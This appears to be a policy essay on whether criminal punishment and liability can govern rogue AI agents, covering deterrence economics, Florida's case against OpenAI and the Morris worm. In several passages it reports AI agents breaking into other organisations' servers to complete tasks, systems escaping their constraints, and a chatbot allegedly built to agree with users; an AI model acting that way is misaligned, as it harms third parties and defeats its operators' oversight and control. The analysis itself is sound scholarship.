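# Crime as a Model for Governing Rogue AI Agents: Accountability and the Limits of Enforcement

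## The argument for punishing people, and the conditions it depends on

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. A rogue agent is an AI agent that does serious harm or breaks the law without a person telling it to. To limit such harm, governments can write rules in advance for developers (the companies and people that build AI models), for instance by requiring tests before release. They can also wait until somebody gets hurt and then punish whoever is responsible, as they do with burglary and fraud.

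Some people think punishment is enough. They argue that criminal law has never stopped every crime, yet few people consider it useless. Police solve only some burglaries, but the threat of prison deters many people, and householders buy locks. On this view, an AI agent is another instrument people use to do harm, and courts have long experience with such cases. Critics answer that enforcement is always incomplete, that investigators may never find the person behind an agent, and that an agent may do something no person intended.

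### Punish the use, leave development alone

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has argued for punishment in a series of policy papers. Its argument rests on the legal premise that, as Perault (2025) writes in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, "there are no exceptions in the law for AI". Someone who kills with a hammer is guilty of murder, though no legislature has created a special regime for making hammers. Similarly, a person who commits a crime with a computer is liable for it, though no single statute governs how companies build computers. Perault finds the same pattern in the early internet. Lawmakers imposed no duties on the protocols that carry data, web pages and email, but people who used them to break the law remained liable.

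This argument leads to a policy of punishing harmful use and not regulating development. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* uses fraud as an example. A legislature worried about fraud can outlaw it and have offenders prosecuted, or it can require everyone who builds a tool that a fraudster might use to assess that risk in writing. The firm calls regulating development a "bank shot", an indirect way to deal with misuse that prosecutors could target directly.

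The firm's most frequent reason is cost. Audits, impact assessments and compulsory disclosures take money and staff, which large companies have and startups mostly lack. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) point out in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* that some startups do not employ a single lawyer. Rules for development would then protect large companies from competition, whatever else the rules did. This is a good argument, and it applies to most regulation with a fixed cost of compliance.

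The firm also argues that existing law is general enough to adapt. Statutes against fraud, discrimination and deceptive trade practices do not list the tools an offender might use, and neither does negligence law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) supports this view, arguing that AI raises the same kinds of accountability questions that courts have answered for centuries, and that negligence and product liability already supply the basic tools. It concedes that some machine behaviour "may defy easy attribution of fault", especially when nobody can point to a single design flaw or programming mistake. Its example is a lawsuit against General Motors by a motorcyclist struck by a self-driving test vehicle, in which the parties disputed how much the human safety driver and the automated system had each contributed.

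It is also hard to define what to regulate. Perault criticizes lawmakers who classify models by the mathematics used to create them and then impose many duties on anyone who builds models of a given class. Perault's criticism can be extended. A law against fraud doesn't have to define AI, but a law about AI development has to specify which models it covers, perhaps by setting a threshold of computing power. Any definition will include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

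a16z has money at stake. It invests in startups, and rules that put liability on users instead of developers are worth something to such an investor. The firm is open about its interest and turns it around: its funds run for ten to twenty years, so it says it needs an AI market that the public trusts. That may well be sincere. But an investor can want a trusted market and still prefer that somebody else pay for the harm.

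a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* puts punishment of harmful use first among nine proposals, but it also accepts some basic disclosure by the developers of base models. It suggests a federal office to test models for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to evade human control. It calls for the US Justice Department to look for gaps in existing law, and for enforcement agencies to have the budget, staff and technical knowledge to bring cases. The liability guide warns that liability rules become "paper tigers" without real enforcement capacity.

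The guide also proposes a presumption that users are liable for what they prompt an AI system to produce. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption by showing, for example, that the developer had designed the product for wrongdoing. Economists often recommend putting liability on the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, and with AI that looks like the developer, since users cannot rewrite a model. a16z would presume the user liable instead because, it argues, a developer could bring misuse close to zero only by making the model refuse whole categories of request, which would spoil it for honest users.

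### Three situations under one word

Nearly all the examples in these papers are cases of misuse, in which a person intends harm and uses an AI system to cause it. People often include misuse when they use the term "rogue AI", but they also include two situations in which the argument for punishment faces more problems.

If a man tells an AI agent to empty strangers' bank accounts and it does, the agent's skill may make the crime bigger or quicker. But *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability for practising lawyers, concludes that AI leaves the analysis of the user's guilt essentially unchanged, just as a human accomplice would not make the principal offender any less guilty.

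Suppose a company tells an agent to repair a piece of software, and the agent breaks into another firm's server to get a file it needs. Investigators know who the operator is, meaning the person or company that started the agent and gave it its task, but nobody wanted the break-in. The 2026 intrusions by AI companies' own agents were of this kind.

An agent might also run on rented machines under a false name, with no record connecting it to a real person. Its victims may be unable to tell whether it has gone rogue or somebody is directing it for profit. Open-weight models add to the difficulty because their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run and alter the models on private machines that the developers can't monitor.

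a16z's presumption of user liability deals neatly with the man and the bank accounts. It fits the software repair badly, because the company did prompt the agent, though not to commit a burglary. Against an agent with no operator that anyone can find, it yields a defendant whom nobody can name. The firm's reply about spoiled products also loses force once the harm is something no user asked for. A safeguard that keeps an agent out of computers its operator never mentioned takes little away from an honest operator, so the case for making developers and operators build it is stronger than the case for making them police every prompt.

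The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether existing liability law is adequate for harm caused by AI. It notes that victims may struggle to trace harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Agents that work with less human oversight add to the uncertainty.

### The guilty mind

A prosecutor must usually prove both a criminal act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). The act can be a failure to act where the law imposes a duty. The guilty mind is the state of mind that the offence requires, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Most ordinary US offences require that the defendant acted knowingly, aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. Some also require that the defendant meant to do something the law forbids. A person who deliberately avoids learning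 the facts can count as knowing them.

The company with the software fault does not learn of the break-in until it is over, so a prosecutor would have to prove recklessness instead, meaning that the company consciously disregarded a serious risk. Just Security describes two prosecutions that show how hard this is to prove. In one, Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fire in a Pinto's fuel tank killed three people. The prosecutors argued that executives had known of the defect and had put savings ahead of safety, but the jury acquitted Ford.

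The other prosecution, *People v. Knoller*, concerned two large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. Marjorie Knoller had heard repeatedly that they were dangerous, and there had been about thirty incidents in which they threatened people or other dogs or got out of control. Knoller kept walking them through the building without muzzles, and they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the California Supreme Court later held that the charge required awareness of endangering another person's life, "no more, and no less".

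An agent is more like a dog than a car, since a dog also does things its owner did not choose. Knoller faced a murder charge because of the dogs' history. Just Security draws a parallel with AI, suggesting that a developer might face charges if it received repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm and then refused to adopt feasible safeguards that others in the field widely recognised. A general awareness that agents sometimes misbehave would probably not be enough. In effect, the first instance of a new kind of failure would go unpunished, which is tolerable if it does little harm.

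Developers are even harder to punish when somebody else misuses their models. To convict a company of aiding a crime, prosecutors must show that it acted with the purpose of helping the crime succeed. In 2014 they indicted the delivery company FedEx for shipping drugs for online pharmacies that sold without valid prescriptions. They alleged that officials had warned the company several times, but they dropped the case four days into the trial. They succeeded against officers of Backpage, a classified-advertising site whose staff had edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and had coached the advertisers. Backpage had tailored its service to criminals, whereas FedEx had given them the same service as everyone else. In August 2025 a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, applied the same reasoning to software for digital assets when he said that "merely writing code,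 without ill-intent, is not a crime". This is close to what a16z wants, and it means that prosecutors have to look for defendants mainly among users and operators.

When the operator is a company, US law can also hold it liable under *respondeat superior* for crimes its employees commit within their work and at least partly for its benefit. The Supreme Court established this rule for criminal cases in 1909, in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States*. Prosecutors had charged the railroad and its assistant traffic manager with paying illegal rebates to favoured shippers. The company argued that its employees' crimes were not its own, and the Court answered that a corporation can act only through its agents.

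The rule that made the railroad liable for its traffic manager's crime may not extend to AI agents. The agent that broke into a server to finish a repair was, like the traffic manager, doing the company's work for the company's benefit. But the traffic manager had a guilty mind, which the rule attributed to the railroad along with his crime. Unless a court is willing to say that a software agent knows or intends things in the sense the criminal law requires, there may be no crime to attribute to the company. Just Security expects liability through AI agents to become more likely, but does not claim that courts have already accepted it. Its nearest precedent is a civil case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot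 was a separate entity. It found negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness but not a guilty mind, and did not rely on *respondeat superior*.

A legislature could drop the requirement of a guilty mind and make operators strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. Criminal law rarely does this. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a bar that serves alcohol to minors, and offers an economic reason for the rarity. Strict liability is easy to apply, since the state needs to know only how much harm occurred. A rule based on fault also requires the state to find out whether avoiding the harm would have cost more than the harm itself. But prison is expensive for everyone, and strict liability would imprison people who had behaved reasonably. If people obey a fault rule and courts apply it without mistakes, the threat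 of prison deters them and nobody is imprisoned.

### The price of an offence

Whether a threat of punishment deters people depends on how severe the punishment is and how seriously they take the threat. The economist Gary Becker gave this idea its modern form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that offenders want the same things as other people but differ in what they stand to gain and lose from crime. In his model, an offence brings a gain and, with some probability, a punishment.

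Write Y for the offender's income from the offence, p for the chance of punishment, f for the size of the punishment in money, and U for the offender's satisfaction from a given sum. The expected satisfaction from the offence is then

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For someone who cares only about the average outcome, in dollars, this comes to Y − p × f. The offence pays if Y is larger than p × f. Polinsky and Shavell call the gain g and state the rule in its usual form: a person commits the offence if

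g > p × f.

If each offence does harm h and is punished with probability p, the state can make the offender's expected penalty equal the harm by setting the fine at f = h/p, a formula that goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. The fine equals the harm when punishment is certain and rises to a multiple of it when offenders often escape, so that the expected penalty stays the same.

The formula deters only those whose gain is smaller than the harm they do, which makes sense for pollution but seems odd for theft. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that some writers would not count a criminal's gain as a benefit to society. On that view, h/p is too low, and the state should aim for more deterrence, perhaps complete deterrence.

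Take an offence that does $10,000 of harm. If half of all offenders pay, the fine has to be $10,000 / 0.5 = $20,000. If one in a hundred pays, it has to be $10,000 / 0.01 = $1 million. In theory the two policies deter equally well, but an offender who has only $50,000 can pay the first fine and not the second.

| Chance of punishment (p) | Fine needed (h/p) | Fine the offender can pay | Expected penalty |
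|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.2 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.01 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $500 |

If an offender with $50,000 has a one in a hundred chance of being punished, even a fine that takes everything costs the offender only $500 on average, and anyone in that position who stands to gain more will go ahead. For an offence that costs its victims $10,000, the threat of a fine is strong enough only if the probability of punishment, p, is at least $10,000 / $50,000, or one in five. Below that, setting the fine above $50,000 makes no difference because the offender cannot pay it. Prison helps because it can deter people who have no money, and Polinsky and Shavell show that adding it can be worthwhile when fines have reached the limit of what an offender can pay. But a prison term is limited by the offender's lifespan, and a company cannot be imprisoned.

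The model applies to rogue agents because it covers carelessness as well as greed. The gain can be the money an operator saves by leaving out a precaution. Suppose that monitoring an agent costs $2,000 and would prevent the $10,000 of harm. An operator who expects a penalty of $10,000 will pay for the monitoring, but one who expects to lose $500 will not. The threat of punishment affects the agent only through the people who build and run it, so if nobody could have foreseen or prevented what the agent did, the threat deters nobody.

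The firm a16z proposes proportionate penalties, statutory caps on damages in AI cases, and a rule that each defendant pays only its own share. These proposals are reasonable where offenders nearly always face a court. Where most escape, the penalty f has to be well above the harm to compensate, and a cap prevents that. The firm also asks for better-funded enforcement, which would raise p and reduce the need for such high penalties. Its position is coherent if legislatures provide that funding, but much weaker if they pass only the caps.

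Even a well-funded state would let some offenders go. Becker asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders should go unpunished, and the answer is more than zero because police and courts cost money. Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar result for fines. Raising the probability of punishment until the expected penalty equals the harm is not worthwhile, because in their model the last few offences this prevents do hardly more harm than good, and catching those offenders costs money. Every legal system therefore has an enforcement gap, the share of offences for which nobody is punished. This gap leaves residual harm, the harm that still occurs after the law has been enforced as far as it will be. Accepting it is sensible when each offence does limited damage, but the argument does not show that a gap is acceptable when a single offence could do enormous damage.

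### Why a bigger penalty is a poor substitute for a better chance of getting caught

In Becker's formula, a 50% chance of losing $20,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million are equivalent. But Becker noted in 1968 that people with judicial experience believed the chance of conviction mattered more than the punishment. Later research has mostly supported them. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed it and concluded that the certainty of apprehension deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment (Nagin, in *Deterrence*). This finding is the first point in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for policymakers from the US National Institute of Justice.

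Nagin relies on five studies of the threat of prison. In California, a third conviction for certain serious felonies could bring 25 years or more. People with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than comparable people with one, a moderate effect for such a severe threat. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes by people with felony records had no apparent effect. Young people in Florida barely changed their behaviour when they turned 18 and became subject to the harsher adult courts. A national survey found that young men who reached the adult threshold expected a 5.2 percentage point higher chance of jail for stealing a car, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

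The fifth study was a randomised trial with people who owed court-ordered fines. The imminent and almost certain threat of a short time in jail got many of them to pay. Nagin infers that the first months of a sentence deter people, but that adding years to a long sentence provides little extra deterrence, possibly none. This may be partly because an arrest damages people's standing with family, friends and employers, even if the sentence is light.

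Most of this evidence concerns individuals who faced prison. A company with a legal department may come closer to Becker's calculating offender than a teenage car thief does, and large fines may well deter companies. But people who expect to stay hidden fear neither the sentence nor the disgrace, so doubling the maximum penalty deters them less than raising their chance of being caught.

### Liability or rules in advance

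The alternative is to stop relying on punishment alone. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) identified four factors that bear on the choice between making people pay for harm afterwards and regulating them beforehand. Shavell was writing about accidents and civil lawsuits, but the reasoning also applies to fines.

Two factors usually favour liability over regulation. One is that the people who run a risky activity may understand the risk better than officials do, in which case it is wise to make them liable and let them choose their own precautions. The other is administrative cost, since regulators have to supervise everybody, while courts deal only with cases in which something went wrong. a16z raises the first factor when it complains that audits are weak proxies for harm, and the second when it complains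 about the cost of compliance for startups without lawyers.

The remaining factors are the chance that the responsible party cannot pay for the harm and the chance that it will never face a suit. Both weaken liability because, in Becker's model, a party's wealth caps f and the chance of escape lowers p. Shavell thought that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment often have these features, and that the state is right to constrain them directly. a16z addresses the chance of escape when it asks for more enforcement. It says much less about harm that exceeds what the responsible party owns, though the startups it wants to protect are the most likely to cause such harm.

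Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and liable parties sometimes escape liability or cannot pay. For AI agents, how often the people responsible escape liability is an empirical question.

### Six conditions

The chance of punishment, p, is the product of the chances that each step towards it succeeds. Nagin makes this point about arrest, conviction and sentence, but with AI agents the steps start earlier. Somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to a person, bring that person before a court and find an offence that fits. If each step succeeds four times in five, p is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and the right fine for $10,000 of harm is about $24,400. If each step succeeds half the time, p is about 0.06 and the fine rises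 to $160,000. If any step always fails, p is zero and no fine is large enough.

Punishing people can therefore achieve what its advocates intend when six conditions hold. Each case below is tested against these conditions.

1. Somebody notices the harm.
2. Investigators can trace it to a person or a company.
3. That person or company is within reach of a court that can enforce its judgment.
4. An existing offence covers what they did or failed to do, including the state of mind that the offence requires.
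5. The penalty, given the real chance of suffering it, is enough to deter others in the same position.
6. Where deterrence fails, society can bear the harm that results.

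## People prosecuted for what they did with AI

The argument for punishment should be strongest when a person intends the harm and AI is only the tool. Prosecutors have now brought enough of these cases to test that argument. They have treated people who make sexual images with AI much like other sex offenders. After a mass shooting at a Florida university, they charged the suspected gunman and then opened a criminal investigation of the company whose chatbot he had consulted.

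### Sexual images

An image generator can turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude, or produce pictures of child sexual abuse from a written description. People who do this generally mean to, so criminal intent is seldom in doubt, and most of the offences covering images of children already existed. The Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) mentions two cases in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. In one, a court sentenced the offender to 135 years in prison for possessing abuse images. Only some of the images were AI-generated, so the sentence is weak evidence of how courts treat AI. In the other, the defendant was facing 100 charges in April 2026, 46 of them for AI-generated images.

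In October 2024 Bolton Crown Court in England sentenced a man to 18 years in prison for offences that included using AI software to turn photographs of real children into abuse images, which he sold online.

The law has gaps. In *United States v. Anderegg*, a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled in February 2025 that prosecutors could not charge a man merely for possessing obscene AI-generated images of children at home. The Supreme Court held in 1969 that the Constitution protects the private possession of obscene material, though that protection does not extend to abuse images of real children. The judge let the charges of producing and distributing the AI images stand, and prosecutors appealed the ruling on possession.

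Florida has also raised its penalties with HB 1159, signed in March 2026, which made offences involving AI-generated abuse images a second-degree felony. If Nagin is right that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment, the higher penalties will probably deter less crime than a few more investigators would.

No federal crime covered publishing fake nudes of adults until President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from the real thing. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim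 is a child. The Act also punishes threatening to publish such images, but not making them, so a man who creates a fake nude of a colleague and shows it to nobody commits no offence under it.

Convicting the publisher doesn't remove the picture from the internet, and the publisher is often unknown. The Act therefore separately requires platforms to take the image down within 48 hours of a victim's request and to provide a way to make that request. This duty took effect on May 19, 2026. The Justice Department enforces the criminal part of the Act, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the duty on platforms. A month before the duty took effect, the FTC told the Senate in its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that it was building a website for complaints about platforms that fail to comply and was still looking for staff with the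 right skills.

The removal duty works even when the second of the six conditions is not met. A victim does not have to identify the person who posted the image, and the FTC does not have to prove that the platform wanted it there. But the duty only limits the damage, because classmates or colleagues may have seen the image and saved copies before the victim finds it and asks for its removal.

It is hard to say how much of this crime goes unpunished. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of abuse images from US internet companies, received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. There is no comparable national count of prosecutions, partly because prosecutors often use the same statutes for AI-generated images as for other abuse images. Florida's attorney general named two cases. Even if American prosecutors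 had brought 10,000 cases, that would be less than one for every hundred reports in 2025.

The figures count reports rather than offenders, so they do not show that an offender's chance of punishment is below 1 percent. One person can make thousands of images, and platforms can report the same image many times. Many of the people involved live outside the United States. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data it had collected to train AI models. Those reports concern training data rather than images that people made with AI. On the other hand, a person who runs an open-weight model on a home computer and shares nothing generates no report. The figures do show that investigators receive far more reports than they could turn into trials, so they have to choose which ones to pursue.

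The European Union has gone further and banned AI "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act after users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and children around the start of 2026.

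It makes sense to target the supplier here. An app may have thousands of users, many of them teenagers whom few prosecutors want to send to prison, so acting against its one supplier is more practical. Stopping the supplier also prevents the images from being made, whereas prosecuting a user happens after the victim has been humiliated. And because the app exists to undress strangers, shutting it down would affect few honest users. Even a16z's proposal leaves room for holding the developer of such an app liable. These reasons are much weaker for a product that hundreds of millions of people use for homework and recipes, such as the one whose developer Florida is trying to hold responsible for a shooting.

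### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman opened fire near the student union of Florida State University in Tallahassee. He killed two people, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, and wounded six. Police shot and arrested Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university. Investigators say Ikner used a former service weapon of his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*).

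Ikner faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. He has pleaded not guilty, PBS reported. The court has postponed the trial from October 2026 to June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*).

For the accused gunman, the first four of the six conditions hold about as well as they ever do. Everyone noticed the crime, police had a suspect at the scene, he is in custody, and murder is a long-established offence. In Becker's terms, the probability of punishment (p) was close to one and its severity (f) was as high as the law allows. The threat still failed to deter whoever fired the shots. Some people who commit mass murder expect to die or want to become famous, and no penalty does much to deter them. Society tolerates this failure because one man with a handgun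 can kill only a limited number of people before somebody stops him.

If anything, AI has made the suspect in the FSU shooting easier to prosecute. More than 200 AI messages are in evidence, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. Prosecutors seldom get such a full record of what a suspect asked about before a crime.

The messages are also the basis for the state's case against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, told reporters that Ikner had asked what type of gun to use, what ammunition went with it, and when he would find more people on campus. The Florida Attorney General's Office's civil *Complaint* (2026) also alleges that Ikner asked how many people he would have to kill to become notorious, that less than a day before the attack he asked what would happen if there were a mass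 shooting at the university, and that minutes before it ChatGPT explained how to operate the handgun. Most of the quoted exchanges come from a lawsuit that Chabba's widow filed in federal court in May 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose the extracts, and no court has yet decided what the whole conversation shows.

### Did OpenAI aid a murder?

Uthmeier announced on April 21, 2026, that Florida's Office of Statewide Prosecution had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier summarized the theory by saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

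The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. It also asked for organisation charts and a list of employees who work on ChatGPT. Prosecutors evidently want to find particular people who knew about the danger. Uthmeier conceded that he did not know whether OpenAI was criminally liable and said his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what".

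OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokesperson, Kate Waters, said that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". She described ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes. She also said that after learning of the shooting, the company identified an account it believed to be the suspect's and passed the information to the police (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

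Like the prosecutors in the FedEx and Backpage cases, Florida faces the problem of proving that the defendant acted with the purpose of helping the crime. Just Security draws three tests from those cases: how detailed the defendant's help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had shaped its business around them.

Florida's argument is strongest in its details. FedEx carried a box and had no part in what the customer did with it, whereas a chatbot composes an answer for the person asking. Someone who reads the many answers about guns, crowds and notoriety may well feel that the chatbot did more than deliver a parcel. But Backpage employees edited the advertisements themselves, so a jury could infer their intent, whereas no one has alleged that anyone at OpenAI read Ikner's messages before the shooting.

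The other two tests favour OpenAI. Almost none of ChatGPT's users are planning a murder, and OpenAI offered Ikner the same service it offers everyone else. The state responds that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users and keep them talking. It cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". If the state is right, this design may be a serious fault in the product, but it shows that OpenAI wanted long conversations, not that it intended a shooting.

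Courts have been reluctant to treat general services as accomplices even in civil cases, which usually require less proof. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a claim that social media companies had aided terrorism by letting terrorists use their platforms. It held that aiding requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". A company does not meet that standard merely by knowing that some users are criminals and doing too little about them.

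Uthmeier's sentence about ChatGPT being a person leaves out the difficulty of proving intent. A human adviser who had followed the whole conversation and kept answering might have understood what was coming, and a jury could ask whether he wanted it to happen. ChatGPT isn't a person in law, so prosecutors have to show that someone at OpenAI had a guilty mind. The people who designed the chatbot had never heard of Ikner. Those who, in Uthmeier's phrase, should have done something may have been negligent, but that wouldn't show that they meant to help a murderer.

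Prosecutors might have a stronger case over a shooting in British Columbia that killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the alleged shooter's account months earlier, but the user opened another. *The Wall Street Journal* reported, according to Michigan Public, that OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's posts and that employees had considered alerting the police, but the company decided not to. If so, people at OpenAI had a warning about this user before anyone died, much as Marjorie Knoller had warnings about her two dogs. A prosecutor could then argue that they recklessly ignored a risk, which is easier than arguing that they wanted people to die. The case would still be hard, because very few of the many people who write about violence go on to kill anyone. OpenAI has since said that it is strengthening its procedure for referring accounts to the police.

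A weak criminal case can still cost a company money. UPS paid $40 million to settle allegations similar to those the Justice Department later dropped against FedEx. A criminal investigation may therefore push developers to take more care even without a conviction. But this deterrent is imprecise, because the pressure depends on how much a company fears a trial, not on whether it committed a crime.

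According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, the investigation was still under way when the state filed its civil suit in June 2026. The state had not charged OpenAI with any crime by then.

### From prosecution to an injunction

Florida's civil suit avoids the problem of proving purpose. The state filed it on June 1, 2026, in a state court in Highlands County, against five OpenAI entities and CEO Sam Altman. Its ten counts include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Besides the shooting, the suit covers suicides, the collection of children's data and advertising that allegedly made ChatGPT sound more reliable than it is.

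The state still has to connect OpenAI's conduct to the harm, and here OpenAI's point about public sources is a good one. If Ikner could have learned the same things from a search engine in ten minutes, a more cautious chatbot might have prevented nothing. The widow's lawsuit answers this objection by arguing that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when a conversation points to a specific plan for imminent harm. Each question about guns or crowds may be harmless by itself, but a system with access to the whole conversation could detect a pattern that a librarian answering one question would miss. It would also report many innocent people to the police, such as novelists and worried parents. The case for requiring such a system depends heavily on how many false alarms it would raise for each real plot, which is an empirical question.

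Much of the suit so far has been about which court should hear it. OpenAI moved it to federal court, where it was assigned to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The federal court sent it back to state court in September. Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) explains that a state consumer-protection claim does not become a federal case merely because it relies on a breach of federal law. The third condition holds because the company is within reach of a court, although deciding which court took more than three months.

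On September 28, 2026, Florida asked the court for an injunction to stop OpenAI from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Rohrer (2026) reported the next day, in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, that the request was part of the June suit. The court had not ruled on it by the end of September.

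The state's grounds had also shifted. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reported Uthmeier's argument that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. According to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026), his evidence included incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and broken into other organisations' servers, sometimes without the company's knowledge. No user had asked for those break-ins, so they are a different problem from a man asking a chatbot questions.

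An injunction of this kind would restrict how OpenAI develops its next models rather than punish it for a death. a16z wants legislatures to avoid this sort of rule, though this one would come from a single judge and bind only one company. Florida began by charging the suspected gunman with murder, which required no new law. It turned to a rule set in advance once it wanted to change how the developer behaved, because the crime it had considered charging the developer with required a purpose that perhaps nobody had.

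## The Morris worm and two later worms: authors of programs that spread

In 1988 a student released a computer program that did far more harm than he had planned. Federal prosecutors faced a problem like Florida's, but they convicted him. The program was a worm, which sends copies of itself from one computer to another. Worms are probably the closest thing to a rogue agent that criminal courts have long experience with. Two later worms, ILOVEYOU and Conficker, did much more damage, and no court convicted the people behind them for it.

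### Morris's mistake

Robert Tappan Morris was 23 and a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that decided his case, wrote that he wanted to show how poor security was on the internet, which then mostly connected universities, government offices and military sites. He meant the worm to enter many computers, use little of their processing time and go unnoticed.

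Multiple copies on one computer would slow the computer and reveal the worm, so Morris had the program check whether a computer already had a copy before installing another. Administrators could have blocked the worm by making their computers always answer yes, so he had it install itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. He also expected copies to disappear when people shut their computers down, which they typically did every week or two.

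A rough calculation shows how little room for error this left. Suppose that every vulnerable computer already has a copy, that a copy lasts a week, and that it checks other computers r times a day. It then makes 7r checks in its lifetime, and one in seven produces a new copy, so on average each copy leaves behind

7r × 1/7 = r

new ones. With fewer than one check a day the worm slowly dies out, but with ten a day the number of copies grows tenfold every week until the machines can't cope. Morris underestimated how often the checks would happen.

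Morris released the worm on the evening of November 2, 1988, from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to hide that it came from Cornell. When he saw how fast it was spreading, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it. By then the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. University computer experts did most of the cleanup and had removed the worm from most sites within two days.

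The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found weak support for the common claim that the worm infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet (GAO, 1989). Someone at MIT had reportedly estimated that 10 percent of MIT's machines were infected, and others had applied that percentage to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and put the losses between $100,000 and $10 million. Most of the known cost was staff time. The worm destroyed no files, but experts told GAO that with slight changes it could have erased them, or altered them for weeks without anyone noticing.

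Investigators found Morris through a friend's phone calls to *The New York Times*. The friend first called anonymously to say that the worm was a harmless experiment gone wrong, and in a later call accidentally referred to its author as "RTM". According to the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018), the newspaper worked out the name from those initials and published it. Agents then confirmed it through interviews and Morris's files. Without the friend's slip, his use of MIT's computer might have protected Morris for longer.

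### What Morris had to intend

It was unclear whether Morris had committed a crime. No federal law dealt specifically with self-copying programs, and the nearest one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, had never been applied to them. GAO doubted, for example, whether slowing a computer down counted as preventing its authorised use. The indictment took eight months, partly because officials disagreed about whether they could prove the charges, according to the reference website findingDulcinea, which cites *The New York Times*.

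The Act punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby damages information or prevents authorised use, causing losses of at least $1,000 in a year. A jury found Morris guilty in 1990. On appeal, he argued that "intentionally" applied to the whole offence, so the government had to prove he meant to lock people out of their computers and cost them money, which he plainly had not meant to do.

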